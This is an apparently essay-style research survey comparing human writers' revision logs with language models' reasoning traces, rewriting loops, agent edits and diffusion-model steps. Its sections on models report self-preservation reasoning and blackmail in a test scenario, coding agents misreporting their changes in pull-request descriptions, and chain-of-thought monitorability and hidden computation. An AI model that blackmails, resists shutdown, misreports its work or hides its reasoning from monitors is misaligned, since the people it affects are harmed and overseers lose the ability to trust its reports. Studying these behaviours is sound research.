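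The share of changes that writers can't explain may be higher than reported. A typical participant made 71 revisions smaller than a word, but the 12 interviewed writers made only 24 comments in total on such revisions. Most of these revisions probably just corrected slips and left nothing to explain, though some may have been like the student's change from "principle" to "principal".

The logs, eye movements and writers' comments showed the same broad pattern. Writers paused longer between sentences than between words. When they looked at their text during a pause between words, their eyes most often stayed within the clause they were writing. Between sentences, they more often looked further back, into the previous sentence. Their comments also shifted from finding words at pauses between words towards planning and checking at pauses between sentences.

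The eye-tracking data weren't useful for every event. Before a revision smaller than a word, a typical participant was looking away from the screen 44% of the time. Révész and colleagues think many of those who looked away were looking for keys on the keyboard.

Agreement between averages doesn't confirm any one explanation. One participant said they chose "capacity" because they had already used "competitiveness" and "competence". A researcher can check part of this by searching the log for those two words. If they weren't in the text before "capacity", the explanation is wrong. If they were, it is more believable, but the participant could have noticed them during the replay and come up with the reason then.

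Researchers could adapt Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders by showing the same replay to a second student, asking why the writer chose "capacity", and comparing the two students' answers. If the answers were as similar as those in the job-application experiment, the writer might be interpreting the replay rather than remembering the session.

### Typists who believed the screen

In a similar test in 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump secretly changed the record that people saw. A computer program showed skilled typists single words to type. On 6% of trials, it put an error into a word that the typist had typed correctly. It also corrected about 45% of the errors that typists made.

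The researchers compared two kinds of evidence. They asked typists whether they had typed correctly, and they measured typing speed, because people normally slow down just after hitting a wrong key. The results came apart when the screen was wrong:

| What the typist did | What the screen showed | What the typist tended to report | Typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed correctly | Correct word | Correct | Normal |
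| Made an error | The error | Error | Slower |
| Made an error | Correct word | Correct | Slower |
| Typed correctly | An inserted error | Error | Normal |

Typists judged their accuracy by what appeared on the screen, although they slowed down after errors in their actual keystrokes. They took credit for the computer's corrections and blame for its errors, even when they judged each word straight after typing it. When Logan and Crump warned them that the computer might interfere, they became fairly good at spotting inserted errors but still took credit for corrections. Medical Xpress (2010) reports Logan's view that typing runs on a kind of autopilot, which can detect errors the typist is unaware of.

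Typists in another experiment could find out what they knew by watching themselves act. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), skilled typists judged the direction from one key to another. Those who only imagined the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at one or who typed the two letters first.

The result about secret corrections is worrying for stimulated recall, because the typists trusted the screen even though they had made the keystrokes themselves only a moment before. But they were typing single words that someone else had chosen, and had little reason to remember them. A student who has spent ten minutes on an argument about museum charges would surely notice if the replay showed the opposite argument. The typists were also reporting whether they had made an error, which is much simpler than explaining why a writer preferred one word to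 another.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues continued Nisbett and Wilson's work with experiments on the reasons people give for their choices. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) describes experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers found very few differences between these reasons and the ones people gave for their real choices.

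Most people care more about choosing a thesis than about choosing between strangers' faces, so writers may be harder to fool. Researchers could test this by editing the replay to show a student a change that never happened, such as "unfair" replaced with "expensive", and asking what was wrong with "unfair". If students readily explained changes they hadn't made, their explanations of real changes would be much weaker evidence.

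### Keeping the sources apart

Even an accurate replay can influence the explanation that researchers want to check against it. A writer who sees "ignored" replaced by "overlooked" can infer, as any reader could, that the first word was too harsh, without remembering why they made the change. Researchers who then treat the log and the explanation as two independent sources are partly counting the log twice.

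The same problem affects the agreement between eye movements and comments in the study of Mandarin speakers. The replay marked each point of gaze with a red circle, and Révész and colleagues told participants what the circles meant, so the writers could see where they had looked. Someone who watched the circles jump back to an earlier sentence might reasonably say they had been checking their argument, whether or not they remembered doing so. Showing writers their gaze gave them more help in remembering, but it made the replay a weaker test of whether they remembered.

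Galbraith and Vedder think writers' comments are valuable when combined with more objective measures, even though people may rationalise after the fact. That seems right if either source could have contradicted the other. Researchers could ask writers about important changes before showing them the replay, then show it and record whether their account changes. They could also leave the gaze marks out of the replay and use the eye-tracking data afterwards to test what writers said about rereading.

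Suppose the journalist says, before seeing any replay, that they changed "ignored" after opening the council's minutes and finding no sign that anyone had read the warning. The log would show whether the minutes were open in another window shortly before the change. If they weren't, the journalist misremembered or used a paper copy. If they were, the account is much more credible, although the journalist might have read the minutes and still changed the word because of the council's lawyers.

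## How a model's revision history is produced

All the experiments so far were on people. The fifth premise is that what holds for people's revision records also holds for models', and one way to test it is to look at how models' records are produced.

Besides reasoning traces, three other kinds of record are common. In a rewriting loop, software asks a model for a draft, then a critique, then a new draft. A coding agent is a model that can run commands and change files, and it leaves behind a series of edits with messages describing them. A diffusion language model fills in a block of text over several steps, and some of these models can replace words already in the block. This is how all four compare with a keystroke log:

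| Record | What it stores | What gets overwritten | What the next step reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystroke log | Every key press, with its time | Text on the screen, though the log keeps it | The screen and the writer's memory |
| Reasoning trace | Every token, in order | Nothing | The whole trace so far |
| Rewriting loop | Each complete draft, and usually the critiques | The whole draft, each time | Whatever the software passes on, usually the last draft and its critique |
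| Agent's edits | Versions of files, commands and messages | Parts of files | The files it opens and its earlier commands and messages |
| Diffusion model | The finished text, and earlier steps if someone saves them | In some models, any word in the current block | The whole block as it stands |

### Corrections without a backspace key

Here is an invented reasoning trace about the council:

> The council ignored the warning. Wait, "ignored" suggests that they had read it. "Overlooked" is fairer. The council overlooked the warning.

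The journalist deleted "ignored", but an ordinary language model can only add tokens to the end of its text. To correct something, it writes a new sentence, and the old one stays. If a model had written "ignored", that word would still be part of its input when it produced "overlooked" and everything after that.

Someone using the model through a product may see only a summary of this trace. The summary is a separate text, and it could easily reduce these four sentences to "I considered which verb was fairest", leaving out that the model first wrote "ignored".

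A rewriting loop replaces a whole draft at a time. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, gives the example of Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model drafts an answer, criticises it against written principles and rewrites it. The model produces every word of the new draft, including the sentences that don't change. When a sentence stays the same, the model has copied it out, whereas a person revising an essay would probably have left it alone. A word that differs might therefore be a response to the critique or just an inexact copy.

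The software also controls what the model receives at each step. If it passed on a draft without the critique, the critique could not have caused the next change, even though it appears immediately before that change in the full record.

An agent's edits are closer to an ordinary version history, because the agent can change one line of a file and leave the rest, and version-control software keeps the earlier states. The agent's messages about its edits are separate from the files, so readers can compare the two.

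### Timing and uncertainty

A model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, or stages of calculation. It does roughly the same amount of work for the "the" in "the warning" as for a "not" that reverses a conclusion. If it needs more computation than one pass provides, it has to write more tokens. It can't pause for 160 seconds before the first sentence, the way Hayes and Flower's writer did, so the premise that thinking happens in pauses hardly applies to it.

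Tokens still reach the user at uneven speeds, mostly because of the hardware and the software that runs the model. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that when a machine is serving only a few requests, it spends far longer moving the model's weights and stored context out of memory than calculating. Speculative decoding is a common way to save time. A small model drafts perhaps eight tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. This can produce three to six tokens per pass, so the text comes out in clumps that look like a writer's bursts. A long clump means the small model predicted the large model's output well, which is weak evidence that the text was predictable, but it doesn't mean the large model stopped to think beforehand.

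The nearest counterpart to hesitation is how widely the model's probabilities are spread over the possible next tokens. Researchers usually measure this spread as entropy. The formula is the one Roeser and colleagues applied to disagreement about spellings, with each token's probability in place of the share of people who used each spelling. Suppose that after "The council" a model gives "ignored" a probability of 0.4 and "overlooked" and "missed" 0.3 each. The entropy is 1.57 bits. If "ignored" had a probability of 1, the entropy would be zero. A stored trace doesn't normally contain these probabilities, but anyone who has the model can recover them by running it over the text again.

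Most tokens in a trace have low entropy. According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), the high-entropy minority often includes connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "because". The paper calls these high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the choice of token can send the reasoning in different directions. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise treats high entropy as a sign that the model has several competing options, and warns that averaging over a long trace hides these moments, much as a mean interval hid Ana's and Ben's hesitations.

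High entropy can come from a choice that hardly matters. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's". If each has a probability of one half, the entropy is 1 bit. If a model instead has a 90% chance of stating its answer and a 10% chance of writing "wait" and starting again, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, though the choice matters far more.

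*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens involved in planning had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were involved in planning. Similarly, the students were most likely to hesitate before a sentence, but most of their hesitations occurred elsewhere. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies that remove the less useful parts of traces and finds no consensus on whether high entropy marks real decision points or mere uncertainty.

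Entropy also differs from hesitation because the software usually picks the next token partly at random. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the model may write "overlooked" instead of "missed" only because of the random draw. Its internal computation explains why both words were likely, but may not explain why it wrote one instead of the other.

### Text as working memory

A person can multiply 17 by 24 mentally and then type 408, recording a result they already had. But when a language model calculates, the text it writes can be part of the calculation.

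Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information moves through the network in one direction, from early layers to late ones. Later passes can read some of the intermediate results from earlier passes, but a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only as a written token. Suppose, to simplify, that a network working out 17 × 24 can do one piece of arithmetic per pass. It writes "340" for 17 × 20 and then "68" for 17 × 4. Both numbers are now in the input, so another pass can add them. If the network has `L` layers, a single pass allows a chain of at most `L` dependent steps. Over `n` tokens the chain can be up to about `n × L` steps long, but only if it keeps passing through the text.

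Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model of this kind must use its trace as working memory when a task is hard enough. They add that people can understand the trace by default, because models learn from human language before they learn to reason at length. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits Emmons and colleagues (2025) with a similar result, that the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation on hard enough tasks.

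A language model takes its earlier tokens as input by design, including those in its revision history. This gives the history an advantage over a keystroke log, which writers don't use at all. Researchers can't make as strong a claim about the draft on a writer's screen. Galbraith's account gives a writer's own words a similar role, but it remains a theory.

The argument doesn't cover every trace. Korbak and colleagues distinguish what a model needs to write down from what it only tends to write down. Replacing "ignored" with "overlooked" surely doesn't require many dependent steps, so the model could have done it without writing the remark about fairness. The argument is strongest for long proofs and complicated plans, and weak for word choices.

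Korbak and colleagues point out that, even on a hard task, the trace may contain only some of the reasoning, and that a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. During training, developers often reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, but if they also penalise length, the model may learn to skip steps that a reader would need. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes the trace as a learned representation whose contents depend on such pressures, and reports that training can also make traces more informative.

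Korbak and colleagues discuss showing raw traces to users, who could then report problems. They make no recommendation, because developers might respond by training their models to produce traces that look safe, which could make the traces less reliable as evidence.

### Running the model again

Unlike a student who writes the same essay twice, a model doesn't remember its first attempt unless the software supplies it. Researchers can cut off a trace at any point, have the model continue from there a hundred times, and compare the results.

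For the council sentence, they could delete the remark about "ignored" and have the model continue 100 times, then do the same with the remark in place. If the model reached "overlooked" about 90 times in both cases, the remark made little difference. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes measures of this kind, including one for how much an earlier sentence raises the chance of a later one. It also warns that the estimates become unreliable when few of the continuations differ in meaning from the original sentence.

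Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used reruns to test the reasons stated in models' traces. They gave four models a scenario in which the model could blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations for every sentence. Some traces contained statements of self-preservation, such as that the model's survival came before other ethical considerations.

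After a sentence is deleted, a model may write something similar a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues kept removing the content until it stopped reappearing, and then looked at what the model decided. Statements about self-preservation stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, and their absence had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more.

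The researchers suggest that the self-preservation statements were closer to rationalisations than causes. That is a reasonable reading, and it is a direct problem for taking a model's stated reasons at face value. But they removed only a sentence, so if something in the network favours the model's survival, it could still affect the outcome without the model mentioning it.

The effect of editing a trace also depends on where the inserted text comes from. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern that were handwritten or taken from other traces, the models' decisions barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model itself had generated them at that point. An experimenter who inserts an artificial correction and sees no effect could therefore wrongly conclude that the text has no influence.

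In another of their experiments, a model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For 40 questions where the hint worked, the researchers chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the opening part of the trace, and let the model finish. The more of the trace they supplied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. So the written steps helped produce the hinted answer, although none of them mentioned the hint.

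Researchers can't do this with the journalist. They can ask whether the journalist would have kept the word "ignored" without the thought about fairness, but they can't rerun that moment a hundred times with the thought removed.

### Self-correction as a learned style

A reader might still learn very little from the word "wait" if models have simply learned that careful reasoning sounds that way. Boggia makes a related argument about finished prose, where writers use epanorthosis, the classical name for returning to what one has just said to strengthen, soften or retract it. In Boggia's example, "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation," nobody had first believed it was a course and then changed their mind. The Roman rhetoric teacher Quintilian had already noted that pretended second thoughts make a speaker seem less calculating to a judge.

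Boggia thinks that models overuse constructions like "not X but Y" because of promotional writing in their training data and, probably more important, because the people who rate answers prefer confident ones. Both explanations are plausible, but Boggia doesn't test either. Boggia's measurements compare three Claude models with human writing in seven genres. In speeches, the models used these constructions 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human orators. In informal answers to questions, the models used them 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for people. The samples were small, and Boggia acknowledges that neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

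In a further experiment, Boggia gave a smaller open model extra training on plain Italian prose. This cut its apparent self-corrections by about 98%, and the output still read as coherent text on the assigned topic. Since the model could do the task without them, most of these self-corrections probably weren't correcting anything. However, Boggia didn't measure whether the content stayed the same.

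These results concern speeches, advertisements and essays. Boggia accepts that "wait, let me reconsider" can be useful in a reasoning trace whatever its origin, because it becomes part of the input and makes other lines of reasoning more likely. Boggia also asserts, without offering evidence, that nothing inside the model represents a change of mind. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that backtracking appears almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal activity shows a large shift towards a different answer. Macar and colleagues found that "wait" was 30% less common when the model had received a hint, which has no obvious explanation if "wait" is only a mannerism.

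A phrase can also be both learned and informative. English speakers learn to say "ouch" from other people, and mostly say it when something hurts. Similarly, models learned to write "wait" from human text, but that doesn't settle what triggers it in a particular trace.

### What models change when they edit

Researchers who have drafts and files can at least compare what a model changed with what somebody asked for. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues used 86 students' essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

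The models made larger changes to the essays than the students did, and the models' changes moved the essays in much the same direction, while the students' changes moved them in various directions. Students' revisions typically altered the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%, while the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60%. The models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56% when told to make only minimal edits.

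Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready. A model asked only to correct the grammar wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but America still wasn't ready. This changes the meaning by Faigley and Witte's test, but it is hard to see as a change of mind, because the new claim about the benefits undermines the conclusion.

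van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, found the same uniformity in newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 personal stories under three different instructions, which made 2,700 rewrites. All three models moved all 13 measures of style in the same direction, with fewer first-person pronouns, for example, and longer words. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller but didn't reverse them. The rewrites also contained fewer words that express causes, such as "because", although that measure was less stable than most when the models repeated the task.

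A shift that appears across 300 stories by different people can't mainly be a response to faults in each one. When a model removes "because" from a story, the reason is more likely a tendency to cut the word often in any story than a weakness in that story's explanation. Human writers have habits too, but a researcher can measure a model's by running hundreds of texts through the same instruction before interpreting any single change.

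The two studies seem to disagree about whether rewriting changes meaning, but they could both be right. Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise that meaning changes, while van Nuenen reports that rewrites stayed close to the originals, with similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.90 compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts. The scores come from software that compares the general content of two passages, so a story that keeps its events can score highly even if one sentence now makes the opposite claim.

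Damage can also build up over a long series of edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including computer code and music notation. After 20 interactions, three leading models of early 2026 had corrupted a quarter of the content on average. The errors were sparse but severe, and nothing flagged them. A version history would contain every error, mixed in with the edits the user requested.

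An agent's own account of its edits might help to separate the two. Programmers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a description. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its language fitted the task. By this measure, 1.7% of descriptions clearly did not match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% to 8.7% across agents.

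The true rate could well be higher than 1.7%, because the researchers' method missed nearly half of the clear mismatches in a sample they checked by hand, and they didn't count partial mismatches. They classified 432 full or partial mismatches by type. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, in 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished. Some of the false claims may have been plans that the agent never carried out, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes at all.

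Most descriptions in this collection broadly matched the code, even allowing generously for missed cases. That is encouraging, but the match covers only what the agent changed. A description can correctly report that the agent replaced one function with another but give the wrong reason, and comparing it with the files wouldn't reveal the error.

### Models that can overwrite their own text

Like a person at a keyboard, a diffusion language model doesn't have to work from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each step, in any order. But the standard version can't change a word once it has filled it in, as Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes the two main ways developers have added revision: the model can overwrite a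 word directly, or it can turn the word back into a blank and fill it in again later.

DiffusionGemma, an open model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, starts from random tokens instead of blanks. It works on one block of 256 positions at a time. At each step it reads the whole block, proposes a token for every position, keeps the proposals with low entropy and puts new random tokens everywhere else. After about 12 steps on average, it adds the finished block to the text and can no longer change it.

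A raw log of these steps would be full of deleted words that the model never proposed. If "ignored" appeared at the third step and was deleted at the fourth, it might have been a rejected wording or random filler. A reader would first have to separate rejected wordings from filler, as Baaijen separated typing slips from other revisions.

Some of the overwriting matters. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) reports that freezing each of DiffusionGemma's tokens as soon as the model accepted it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points. In other models, much of the overwriting seems to achieve nothing. In *Sumi*, Ye, Kudo and colleagues (2026) had their diffusion model answer 30 questions from each of four tasks, then gave it extra passes over the completed text. Depending on the task, 58% to 100% of the extra steps overwrote at least one token, but at most 1% of the tokens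 in the final text were different, so most of the replaced tokens had evidently come back. Only one of the 120 answers changed. A reader would suspect doubt if a person kept deleting and retyping a word, but in the model this pattern probably reflects little more than random selection among tokens.

Zheng and colleagues trained a model to revise but found that it seldom did. In 1,037 runs, 98.72% of positions kept their first token, and 94.3% of the changes came in the last fifth of the steps. The system's rules limited when and how much the model could revise, which partly explains the timing.

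A diffusion model's finished text can also mislead readers about the order in which the model wrote it. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to state the answer before the reasoning. At the fourth step, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning further down the block, and the answer changed to 8, which is correct. In the final text, the 8 comes before the reasoning that helped to produce it.

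DiffusionGemma also passes a numerical blend of the likely candidates for each position from one step to the next, and this blend isn't directly readable. Engels and colleagues estimate that if the blend were impossible to interpret, the model could carry out a chain of hidden computation up to 28.6 times as long as the ordinary model it came from. They found that they could limit the blend to candidates with a probability above 3% without hurting performance, and that these were mostly guesses at the final wording. If those candidates count as readable, the estimate falls to 1.1 times.

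Some of the discarded tokens were intermediate results rather than early guesses at the final wording. Engels and colleagues had the model continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In one successful run, the model first wrote the 3, used the number to work out the later terms, and then replaced the digit with "Gold". The 3 doesn't appear in the finished text, so a reader can see it only if the intermediate steps were saved.

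## Whether a model's corrections change its answer

The third premise is that writers make the changes that matter on the page, and that each written change is a change of mind. Nobody can tell what the journalist would have written if "ignored" had not been deleted. A reasoning trace for a problem with a known answer is easier to check, because it often contains several answers along the way.

Here is an invented trace about how many 48-seat buses a school needs for 130 pupils:

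> 130 divided by 48 is about 2.7, so the answer is 2. Wait, two buses carry only 96 pupils. The answer is 3. Let me double-check. Three buses have 144 seats, which is enough. The answer is 3.

This trace contains three candidate answers: 2, 3 and 3. The model changes from a wrong answer to the right one after "wait", and gives the same answer again after the double-check.

A reader might believe that a correction changed the answer, that it improved it, or that the model was really unsure when it wrote the correction. One of these can be true without all three being true. The double-check changed nothing, but the model may still have been unsure. If the model had gone from 3 back to 2, the correction would have changed the answer and made it worse.

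### Answers that stay the same

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted how often models' answers change. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models working on five sets of maths problems. The models ranged from 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 685 billion, in DeepSeek-R1. Another language model listed the candidate answers in each trace in order. People checked 100 of the traces and judged that 94% of the listed answers had been extracted correctly.

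Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection, and they sort reflections by what happens to the answer:

| Answer before | Answer after | Example from the bus problem | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3, then 3 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 2, then 2 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | 2, then 3 | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 2, then 4 | Neither |
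| Right | Wrong | 3, then 2 | Neither |

More than 90% of reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it. A reader who took every reflection as a change of answer would therefore be wrong at least 90% of the time. The text after the first candidate answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens but raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

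The 2% figure understates how useful reflections are, because most first answers were right and needed no correction. The share of wrong first answers that the models went on to fix is more informative. Kang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a detector that stopped it at its first candidate answer. Letting the model continue past that point cut its average error rate by about a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%. On MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems, the error rate fell from 5.6% to 2.6%. Some of the difference may come from the detector, which could have stopped the model at a line that wasn't really an answer.

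The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so their reflection seems to be a habit rather than a response to uncertainty.

This method misses some corrections because it starts counting at the first candidate answer. If a model corrects an error halfway through a calculation, before stating any answer, the method treats the correction as ordinary working. These results therefore provide little evidence about corrections made early in a trace.

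### Why training on long reflections still helps

If reflections rarely change the answer, it seems odd that training on traces full of them improves models. To investigate, Kang and colleagues took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two ordinary language models on each version. Every version contained 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest traces covered about twice as many problems as the one with the longest (6,754 compared with 3,405).

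The models trained on the longest traces were, on average, 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later reflections for only 0.3, even though these models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. The researchers suggest that a long trace shows several ways to solve one problem, which helps a model with new problems. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

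They also varied the share of training traces that contained a real correction, from none to all. Across these mixtures, accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points for either model, and after a wrong answer, a model's chance of getting the next one right stayed at roughly 4 to 6%.

Training on examples of double-checking can evidently teach a model to double-check and make it more accurate, without the double-checks contributing much to its accuracy. This is one way self-correction can become a learned style. Frequent checking in a strong model's traces is therefore poor evidence that the checking made it strong.

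### Changes of approach

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for a larger kind of correction, in which a model says it is reconsidering and then changes its plan. They call this a shift. They trained small models on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of a crowded grid, and collected over a million traces at different stages of training. A trace counted only if it contained a phrase such as "wait" and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, judged that the plan had materially changed. By this standard, 6.31% of traces contained a shift.

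The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. It would be easy to conclude that changing its approach ruined the model's chances, but separating the three tasks gives a different picture:

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword clues | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
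| Rush Hour | 14.3% | About 0% | About 0% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of traces for each task shows that about 83% of all shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, whether or not it changed its plan. On crossword clues, traces with a shift were twice as accurate as those without one.

Differences between problems can distort the figures within a task in the same way. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy problem, gets 90% right, and shifts in 10 of them. It also makes 100 attempts at a hard problem, gets 10% right, and shifts in 50. Assume shifts have no effect on accuracy for either problem. When we combine the problems, attempts with a shift are right 23% of the time (14 out of 60), and attempts without one are right 61% of the time (86 out of 140). The whole gap arises because the model shifts more often on the hard problem.

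d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro dealt with this by using regressions that compare attempts at the same problem. In maths, the raw gap of 18.4 points shrank to 8.3. They also ran separate analyses at four temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The gap was 6.2 points at the highest temperature and only 0.3 to 1.1 points at the other three. It is strange that the combined estimate is larger than all four separate ones, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size. For crossword clues, the combined analysis found no reliable difference.

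Even a fair comparison between attempts at the same problem wouldn't show that shifts do harm, because a model has more reason to change its plan when an attempt has already gone wrong. Attempts with shifts could therefore fail more often even if the shifts didn't cause the failures.

People also disagree about what counts as a shift. On a sample of 20 traces, human annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the annotators' majority verdicts much more closely, with a score of 0.79.

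D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report two conflicting rates of shifts for DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500. Their main text gives 0.00 to 0.25% of traces, but their detailed results list 188 to 207 shifts in every 4,000 traces, or 4.70 to 5.17%. The higher range is probably right, because it comes with counts and fits the 4.96% in their summary of all the models.

Even 5% seems low for a model known for reconsidering its answers. This may be because the prompt set a limit of 750 tokens per maths problem, which left little room for written corrections. In the study by Kang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B used an average of 5,755 tokens on the same problems. DeepSeek-R1 also got only about 53% of the problems right under these conditions, although leading models at the time scored above 95%.

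### Before and after the answer becomes likely

A "wait" can have different effects at different points in a trace. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) cut traces short at many points, made the model answer immediately, and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer. In traces that reached the right answer, this probability tended to rise suddenly rather than steadily.

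The researchers call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A rethink often introduces a new consideration, as in "Wait, but in this case", while a recall more often introduces a check of an answer the model would already give if interrupted. In the bus trace, the jump would probably come around the sentence about 96 pupils, so the double-check would come after it.

This may explain much of what Kang and colleagues found. The jump has often already happened by the time a model states a candidate answer, so the reflections they counted had little left to change. The corrections most likely to change the answer come earlier, in the part of the trace that they treated as ordinary working.

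Hwang and colleagues also compared two models built on the same base model, one then trained on about 800,000 examples and the other on about 1,000. The model trained on fewer examples wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" before the jump. But the other model's "waits" were about four times as likely to come shortly before a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the right answer. A thousand examples seem to be enough to teach a model to write "wait", but not to use it well. A reader therefore can't assume that the word is equally good evidence in two models' traces.

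At the start of a new paragraph, the model with more training gave "wait" an average probability of 25.8% in traces that ended with a wrong answer, compared with 15.4% in traces that ended with a right one. Yet when the researchers blocked the words most closely linked to wrong answers, including "wait", "alternatively" and "but", the model's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. We would expect this if such words appear more often when a model is likely to answer wrongly, but sometimes help it reach the right answer. The blocked words also included "if" and "in", so some of the loss may be unrelated to corrections. For the model with less training, blocking a similar list raised accuracy by one percentage point.

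None of this measures doubt directly. If models wrote corrections because they were unsure, shifts should be more common in traces with high average entropy. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found this pattern for crossword clues but the reverse for maths. But an average over a whole trace is a crude measure of doubt at one moment. Boppana and colleagues did find a link between backtracking and large shifts in a model's internal activity.

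### Changing one step and running the rest again

A more direct way to test whether a correction affected the answer is to rerun the trace with and without it. Suppose the model in the bus problem answers 3 in 95% of the continuations that include the sentence about 96 pupils. If it still answers 3 in 90% of them when that sentence is replaced with another, it would usually have found its mistake anyway, perhaps one sentence later. If the share falls to 20%, the correction made a large difference in this trace.

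Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, replaced steps with incompatible ones and reran everything that followed. If the model still reached the right answer, the original step probably wasn't necessary. On their measure, steps averaged 0.41 out of 1 in the original traces and 0.88 after pruning, so the traces evidently contained a lot that the answer didn't depend on. But the researchers applied this test to only ten questions and to every kind of step, so the results don't show how many corrections were unnecessary.

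Other experimenters have planted errors to see whether models correct them. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a model's own correct solutions to competition problems and removed the sentences that stated the answer. They put each solution at the start of a new trace, added the word "Alternatively", and let the model continue. In a second version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10 and left the rest of the working unchanged.

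| Model | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with the altered number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The surrounding working was still correct, so a careful check should have exposed the altered number. But the models wrote only slightly more when the number was wrong. The first averaged 1,120 tokens instead of 946, and the second averaged 8,087 instead of 7,930. This is good evidence that an answer written early in a trace can influence the final one. It also means a reader can't take the absence of a correction as a sign that the model checked its work and found it sound.

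Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted much bigger mistakes in models' reasoning traces. For example, the trace for a question about a polynomial might begin with reasoning about photosynthesis. When asked whether such a passage addressed the question, the larger models almost always recognised that it did not, but they often continued that line of reasoning when the passage was in their own trace.

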